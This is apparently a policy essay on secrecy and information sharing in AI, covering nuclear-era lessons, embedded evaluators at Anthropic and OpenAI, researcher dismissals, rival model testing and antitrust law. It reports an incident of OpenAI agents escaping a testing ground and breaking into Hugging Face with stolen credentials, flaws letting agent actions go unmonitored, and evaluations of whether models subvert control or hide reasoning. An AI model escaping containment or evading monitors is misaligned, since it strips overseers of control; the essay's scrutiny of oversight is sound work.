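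Baruch concentrated on the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically irrelevant. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, even if the violator vetoed a resolution.

American secrecy also distorted the government's view of how much it needed a deal. Groves believed that the American monopoly would last a long time, and he used his control of information to silence scientists who disagreed. Baruch and his advisers were willing to accept failure partly because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Even military planners had little idea how many bombs they had. One plan from January 1946 called for 196, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

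Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The number of nuclear bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Better diplomacy might not have changed this. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Both governments had become more interested in propaganda than in agreement. Many American leaders wanted the bomb to defend Europe, and the inspections needed to reassure them would have exposed too much for Stalin to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success in 1945 or 1946 would probably have required radically different circumstances. Their judgement is less useful for 1944, when Bohr made his proposal and neither side had taken a public position.

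Zaidi and Dafoe's main lesson for AI is that governments can take radical ideas seriously when a technology seems dangerous enough, as influential Americans did when they considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. They also advise governments to involve technical experts and a wide range of other people before deciding what to keep secret, because otherwise the people who control the secrets can control the debate.

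Hatz describes work by Boudreaux and others, who argue that the superpowers were later able to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because each could by then destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. By contrast, the Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI developer that is far ahead should expect rivals to view its proposals for restraint the same way.

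### How far these cases apply to AI

These cases are famous because their consequences were large, which makes them a poor guide to how often sharing secrets works. Few people remember a secret that one government gave another if nothing came of it. Nobody can observe, also, what would have happened if Britain had kept the magnetron or Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as roughly a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the whole outcome. They suggest paying more attention to how people formed their beliefs and made decisions than to how the period ended. On that basis, the evidence that Groves's secrecy misled his own government is stronger than any claim about what Stalin would have done. Even this evidence is lopsided, because historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

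AI also differs greatly from nuclear technology. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear work, so a president could order the Manhattan Project to start or stop sharing information with Britain. By contrast, private companies lead AI development and sell AI around the world, their employees change jobs, and much of the science is public. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little further advantage once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. A leader in AI may therefore be even less willing to give up its position.

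Hatz argues that comparing the bomb with AI can be useful even where they differ, because a difference can show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. One important difference is how soon a thief could use what was stolen. Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's description of the bomb still needed uranium, reactors and four years of work before they could test one. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model would need enough chips to run it, but might be able to start using it within days.

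## On what terms have AI companies let evaluators inside?

In 2026, AI companies began letting outsiders work on their premises, much as the Manhattan Project had let in British scientists. These outsiders, called embedded evaluators, are independent assessors with access to a company's internal systems. The companies and evaluators have published many of their terms, which show which risks each company was willing to take.

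### Why testing finished models was not enough

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests on subjects including hacking and deception.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what these tests can miss. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which testers cannot check by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

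In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI then let METR staff and a Redwood Research employee work in its offices for six days to study what the agents had done.

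On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The two sides then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR.

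### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic's employees may share information with the six METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic keeps some categories of information off limits, including model architecture (the internal design of a model).

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds architecture details from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR may therefore have to persuade the company it is assessing that it needs the information.

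This could matter for safety. Many models now write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes concerns that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator who knows nothing about the architecture may not know how much of the reasoning they are missing.

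The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six's work. This separation reduces the risk that secrets will reach another company through a shared evaluator, although it relies on METR to keep its staff apart.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, so it cannot add a category to hide an embarrassing finding. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers will then know that something is missing and can draw their own conclusions.

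Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of the company's three tiers, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier, so far only METR, have access close to an employee's. According to NDTV, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This is the "starting small" approach, and METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it gained its current access.

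### OpenAI's pilot with four organisations

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or over later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

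- training did not encourage such behaviour
- demanding tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- any reasoning behind it would be detectable

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see models' unedited reasoning and many records of past training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

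METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

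| Subject | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Close to the access of Anthropic's risk staff | Apollo: agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: a few models and selected tests | Evaluators learn more know-how than they need |
| Withheld material | Customer data, legally privileged material and usually architecture | Apollo: material that OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Secrets reach a rival |
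| Talking to staff | Staff may share as they would with a colleague, outside the withheld categories | Apollo: people whom OpenAI has approved. Others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | Employees give away secrets |
| Publishing what staff say | METR controls its findings, subject to redactions | Apollo: only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | A secret or mistaken remark becomes public |
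| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | A public report helps rivals or attackers |
| Disputed redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions | The company hides bad news |
| Conflicts of interest | A team separate from other METR staff | OpenAI screens and approves Transluce's staff | An evaluator passes secrets to another client |

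The Indian Express reports that the companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That ban would end with the assignment, so an evaluator could take a valuable idea to a rival the next day. A cooling-off period before the evaluator could do competing work would address that risk, but it would discourage good candidates unless somebody paid them to wait.

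### What the limits on staff contact cost

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Suppose 5 of a company's 500 researchers know about a serious fault. If evaluators interview 20 researchers at random, they have about a 19% chance of meeting one of the five. If the company chooses the 20 and avoids those five, the chance is zero. But if anyone can approach the evaluators in private, and each of the five is 30% likely to do so, the evaluators have an 83% chance of hearing about the fault. If the five expect the company to find out, and each is therefore only 5% likely to come forward, the chance falls to 23%.

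Private contact with employees can therefore be more useful than a long list of interviews. It is also the hardest kind of access to control, because an employee who wants to report a fault may reveal a training method while explaining it. METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A compromise would be to let employees speak privately about possible dangers, but require a security check before evaluators publish what they heard.

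Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken or careless remarks, but it also lets the company keep true statements out of the report if Apollo cannot establish them independently. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not necessarily what it was.

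Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could help companies hold back by telling rivals about hidden progress sooner, but Transluce cannot do this under its current terms. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could show the board something OpenAI's executives would rather hide, but it does not reassure rivals.

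### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show evaluators what worries employees share with each other.

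Apollo has also become more critical since the pilot began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who said OpenAI treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think this narrow scope could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo is supposed to assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and finding no subversion in one part of one model's training would provide little evidence about that.

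OpenAI replies that there is no standard for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. It has also agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, without mentioning the stronger promise Altman had made earlier that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the accord calls for independent assessments of its safety controls. A narrow pilot could satisfy that while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has.

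The pilot may also be weaker evidence of good intentions because OpenAI was under pressure. Mowshowitz says nobody forced the company to act, but ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week. A company that cared only about its reputation would also have had good reason to let in some evaluators. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI broadened evaluators' access after the pressure eased.

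### Can six people assess a whole company?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because the bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside, but it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks get rotating teams of examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience, he says, while six people at an AI company could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

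John Strand, who owns another security company, is more enthusiastic and calls the agreement exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for. A small team can still find important faults, especially if the company cannot predict where it will look. But finding faults in a few places is much easier than showing that the rest of the company is safe. Krell is right that a report could give false reassurance about what the team had no time to examine.

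The comparison also fails because a bank cannot choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide what to show them. A company can also refuse an assessment altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three days later, Amodei made his proposal for embedded evaluators.

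Anthropic says its evaluators should not own any part of the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

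Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, which makes it harder for Faculty to meet Anthropic's standard of independence. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similarly awkward if OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, as Mowshowitz relates from a press report. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence, but it now works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

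Even an evaluator that takes no money needs access to do its work. Wanting future access gives it a good reason to keep secrets, but also a reason to soften its criticism. One case is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. However, a finding that threatened a product launch would be a harder test.

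Some critics think private evaluators will always have conflicts of interest, as accountants do when they audit the companies that hire them, and that only governments should do this work. A law could stop a company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome report. But a government might want the technology for itself, so a company that trusted METR more than its regulator could reasonably prefer a private evaluator with legal protection.

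### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected employees of leaking details of its model architectures to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with the researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed the suspected employees a week later.

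Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

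Korbak believes he was really fired for warning about losing ways to monitor what AI agents are thinking. Balesni says OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang says the remaining staff can infer from the dismissals that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI denies this. In a 9 October statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

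The statement does not mention METR. The claim that the dispute concerned METR comes mainly from Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The two accounts could both be partly true if the researchers shared more than the rules allowed because they thought an investigation required it.

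The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks after their letter. The dismissals could still make employees less willing to approach evaluators, as in the example where the chance of hearing about a fault fell from 83% to 23%. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would give some protection to staff who followed them, and would let the company point to a specific breach if somebody didn't.

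### What the access has revealed

Evaluators working inside AI companies had already found faults before the autumn agreements. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do similar work at OpenAI. They also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

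OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The later right to discuss redactions is valuable because readers had no way to judge how much was missing.

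The two exercises are good evidence that evaluators can find faults a company has missed, even with one or two people and a few weeks, but weaker evidence that they can judge a company's overall risk. METR's May review of Anthropic shows why that is harder. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was of little use for judging the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument failed to account for how AI could substantially speed up AI research.

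METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. METR published the first review only five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so it probably resulted more from the earlier relationship than from the new access.

### Whether the evaluators can keep a secret

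METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

The losses seem to have been small, but an evaluator with access to several leading companies is an attractive target. Someone who broke into the evaluator's systems might learn secrets from all those companies without attacking any of their own systems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced this risk by giving evaluators company computers. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, those computers stayed on the premises, and company staff accompanied the evaluators.

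Suppose a company is 95% sure of an evaluator's motives and thinks the evaluator has an 85% chance of keeping material secure on the evaluator's own computers. The overall probability that the evaluator will cooperate as agreed is then about 0.81, just below the 0.84 needed for full access to beat limited access in the earlier example. If using company computers raises the chance of keeping the material secure to 97%, the overall probability rises to 0.92, and full access becomes the better choice. But the company would still have reason to withhold a design idea short enough to remember, because its computers cannot protect that.

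## What do rival AI companies tell each other, and what does the law allow?

An AI company can show an evaluator things it would never show another developer, because the evaluator has no competing model to sell. Leading developers still share some information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn each other about customers who copy their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and in September 2026 all three were discussing safety. Warnings and tests raise few problems under American competition law, but an agreement to slow down AI development could be illegal.

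### Warnings about a common threat

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They want to detect and identify customers who break their terms of service by distilling their models. Cybersecurity companies have long shared data about attackers in a similar way.

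A warning like this reveals very little. It might describe a suspicious account or pattern of requests, which would not help a rival build a better model. All three companies could also lose customers to cheap copies, so none has much reason to mislead the others.

Suppose a copying operation uses all three companies' models, and each company has an independent 40% chance of spotting it. If they warn each other, each company's chance of finding out about the operation and being able to stop it rises from 40% to 78%, because only one of them has to spot it.

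Mistakes spread in the same way. If each company wrongly suspects 1% of honest customers, and all three block anyone suspected by any one of them, almost 3% of honest customers lose access to all three. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself is fairer. It is also legally safer, because competitors can break antitrust law by jointly refusing to serve a customer.

When the exchange became public in April 2026, the companies were still limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. They had not yet shown how much of Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation, so it is hard to know how useful the warnings are.

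A government can also pass warnings between rivals. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House that month announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI systems discover. Companies could use it to warn each other without dealing directly, but they would have to trust the government not to exploit the flaws itself.

Some groups give their members privileges as well as warnings. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members share sensitive technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any available to the public. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that this arrangement could break antitrust law. A company outside the group could be less secure than its competitors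 and lack a tool they have.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. Neither company shared its model weights. The testers used the models over the internet, as a paying software developer would, except that each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests.

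Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at obeying their developer when a user gave conflicting instructions, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. On questions meant to tempt a model into inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes.

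A rival has the skill to find faults and a good reason to look for them. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, but here each company knew the other was about to publish too. Each had developed its tests while working on its own models, so the results are better evidence of particular faults than of which company's models were safer. The results also don't cover unreleased models, which a rival would need to know about to judge how close the race was.

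Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms, which ban customers from using Claude to build competing products, but said it would still provide access for safety testing. A narrow arrangement like this can survive a commercial dispute, especially if neither side has shared anything it would want back.

### Talking about pace

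Plans are more sensitive than test results. To agree on a slower pace, companies would probably have to tell each other when they expect to finish their next models and how much computing power they plan to use. A competitor could use the same information to decide when to launch a product or cut its prices.

In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not think they needed an exemption from antitrust law. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down.

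Amodei had just proposed going further. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the second step of his plan was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that succeeded often enough at breaking into computers would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer took it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers.

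*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is consistent with Lehane's statement, which was only about the existing safety discussions.

The talks do not appear to have produced a joint limit on training or releases. Since then, the companies' main public commitments have been ones each can keep without the others, such as letting in evaluators.

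### Joining forces completely

OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes much further than any of this. In it, the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years, and the companies would work out the details case by case.

OpenAI does not seem to have acted on the promise, and it is hard to say when it should. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. To prove it was close, the rival would have to reveal how capable its systems are without knowing whether OpenAI would help or speed up its own work. If several companies were nearly level, each might think the others should join it.

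Some researchers would prefer a single project from the start. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would have no reason to cut corners to beat each other. They could combine their safety researchers and computing power, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

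However, a thief would need to break into only one place. Suppose two separate projects each have a 20% chance of losing their secrets, so the chance that at least one does is 36%. A joint project with more staff might have a 25% chance. Thefts would then be less common, but each would expose the best work of both projects.

A joint project would also lose the independent critics that made the 2025 tests useful. Whoever controlled it would have enormous power, and dissatisfied customers and employees would have nowhere comparable to go. If it included only some countries, the others might see it as a threat and speed up their own AI development.

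The leading company might refuse to join, like the project in the joint venture example, because it would lose its bargaining power by sharing its methods. The companies could avoid some of these problems by combining only their safety research and still developing models separately.

### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. An agreement between competitors solely to produce less is also in this group. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

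Holland & Knight says that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other two. If all three agree not to build one, they keep their customers and save $10 billion each, and the customers go without a better product. The companies could honestly say that the delay made everyone safer, but they would have the same financial reason to agree even if it did not.

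The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price and defended the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

AI companies could reply that a safer model is a better product, which is the kind of benefit courts consider. This argument is weaker when the danger is mainly to people who never bought the product.

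| What rivals do together | What each learns about the other | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings about attackers | Very little | Low, if the information is technical |
| Test each other's released models | Particular weaknesses | Low, if each decides alone what to release |
| Research safety methods | Some know-how | Moderate, depending on the terms |
| Agree to slow development or delay releases | Plans and capability levels | High |
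| Combine their development | Almost everything | High, because they would stop competing |

Any company can still slow down by itself, but agreeing with competitors to do so creates legal risk. This is unfortunate because a company in a race loses the most ground when it slows down alone.

### What the existing rules permit

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the agencies said that well-designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans.

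This seems to cover most of the distillation warnings, as well as reports of flaws in a model or ways to misuse it. It is much less reassuring for companies that want to discuss how fast to develop AI or when to release a model.

The agencies also used to have general guidelines describing some kinds of collaboration between competitors that they would normally not challenge, but they withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for suggestions for a replacement, but AI Central reports that they had not issued one after the comment period closed in May. One research group suggested protecting research collaborations whose members hold no more than 25% of the market. A group containing all the leading AI companies would probably be too large to qualify.

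The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects companies that do research together. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a genuine joint venture. If the members promptly notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple.

The difference between single and triple damages can decide whether a company joins a project. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $300 million to a company, which sees a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over $2 billion of damage. The expected cost is $600 million with triple damages, so the company stays out, but only $200 million with single damages, so it joins. However, the Act protects research that companies do together, and generally not a promise to limit the research that each does on its own.

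A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance. But guidance describes only what the agencies intend to do, so customers and competitors could still sue, though a judge might find the agencies' view persuasive.

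### The dispute over an exemption

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion. The best evidence for his position is that fear of the law has already limited the sharing of distillation warnings, which are harmless. If companies hesitate to share those, they are unlikely to risk discussing a slowdown.

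Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would protect the sharing of information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological attacks, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As Bloomberg describes it, the bill would not cover an agreement to slow down.

Bloomberg reported in September that Congress had added the Banks-Schiff bill to its annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had still not finished the defence bill at the start of December, when lawmakers were trying to attach new chip controls to it. The Banks-Schiff bill was therefore not yet law, and negotiators could still remove it. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

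Officials from both parties oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so such cooperation needs no exemption.

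Safety rules can favour large companies. Tests that cost $50 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue at one with sales of $100 million. AI Central says companies that help set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. Financial ties add to the concern, since Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google another reason to want Anthropic to do well.

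In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the law should do if AI companies agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and claiming they were for safety. Another thought the government should regulate AI developers directly. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

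The two sides are partly talking about different things. Khan and Kanter have a strong case when companies only want to share warnings or test results, and clearer guidance would probably be enough to reassure those companies. An agreement to slow down is much harder to fit within existing law, and guidance could not stop private lawsuits. An exemption would make the most difference for this kind of agreement, but companies could also abuse it most easily here.

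A narrower law could reduce the danger of abuse. It could require a government official to attend the talks, ban any discussion of prices, require the companies to publish their agreement, and end the protection after a year or two. Smaller developers could take part so that the leading companies don't write the rules alone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also set out a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

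Congress could instead set the limits by law. Companies that slowed down to comply would not be making an agreement with each other. They would also have less to fear from a competitor that exceeded the limits, since the government could punish it. But Congress would have to act in time, and it could not set limits for developers in other countries.

### When the rival is in another country

American antitrust law would not stop the United States and China from agreeing to slow AI development, because a treaty between governments is not a private deal between competitors. But no court could reliably enforce such a treaty, and the two governments are trying to hold each other back.

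Export controls limit what American companies can sell or share abroad. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that new controls in June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the government lifted those controls at the end of the month. In November the government made it harder for Chinese developers to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

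These controls may protect an American lead, but they also increase the value of some secrets. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model is especially useful to a developer that cannot buy enough chips. An American company that shared such a method would therefore give up more than it would without the controls.

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements,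 which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from one country and broke into important systems in the other, the second country might think the first had attacked it. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

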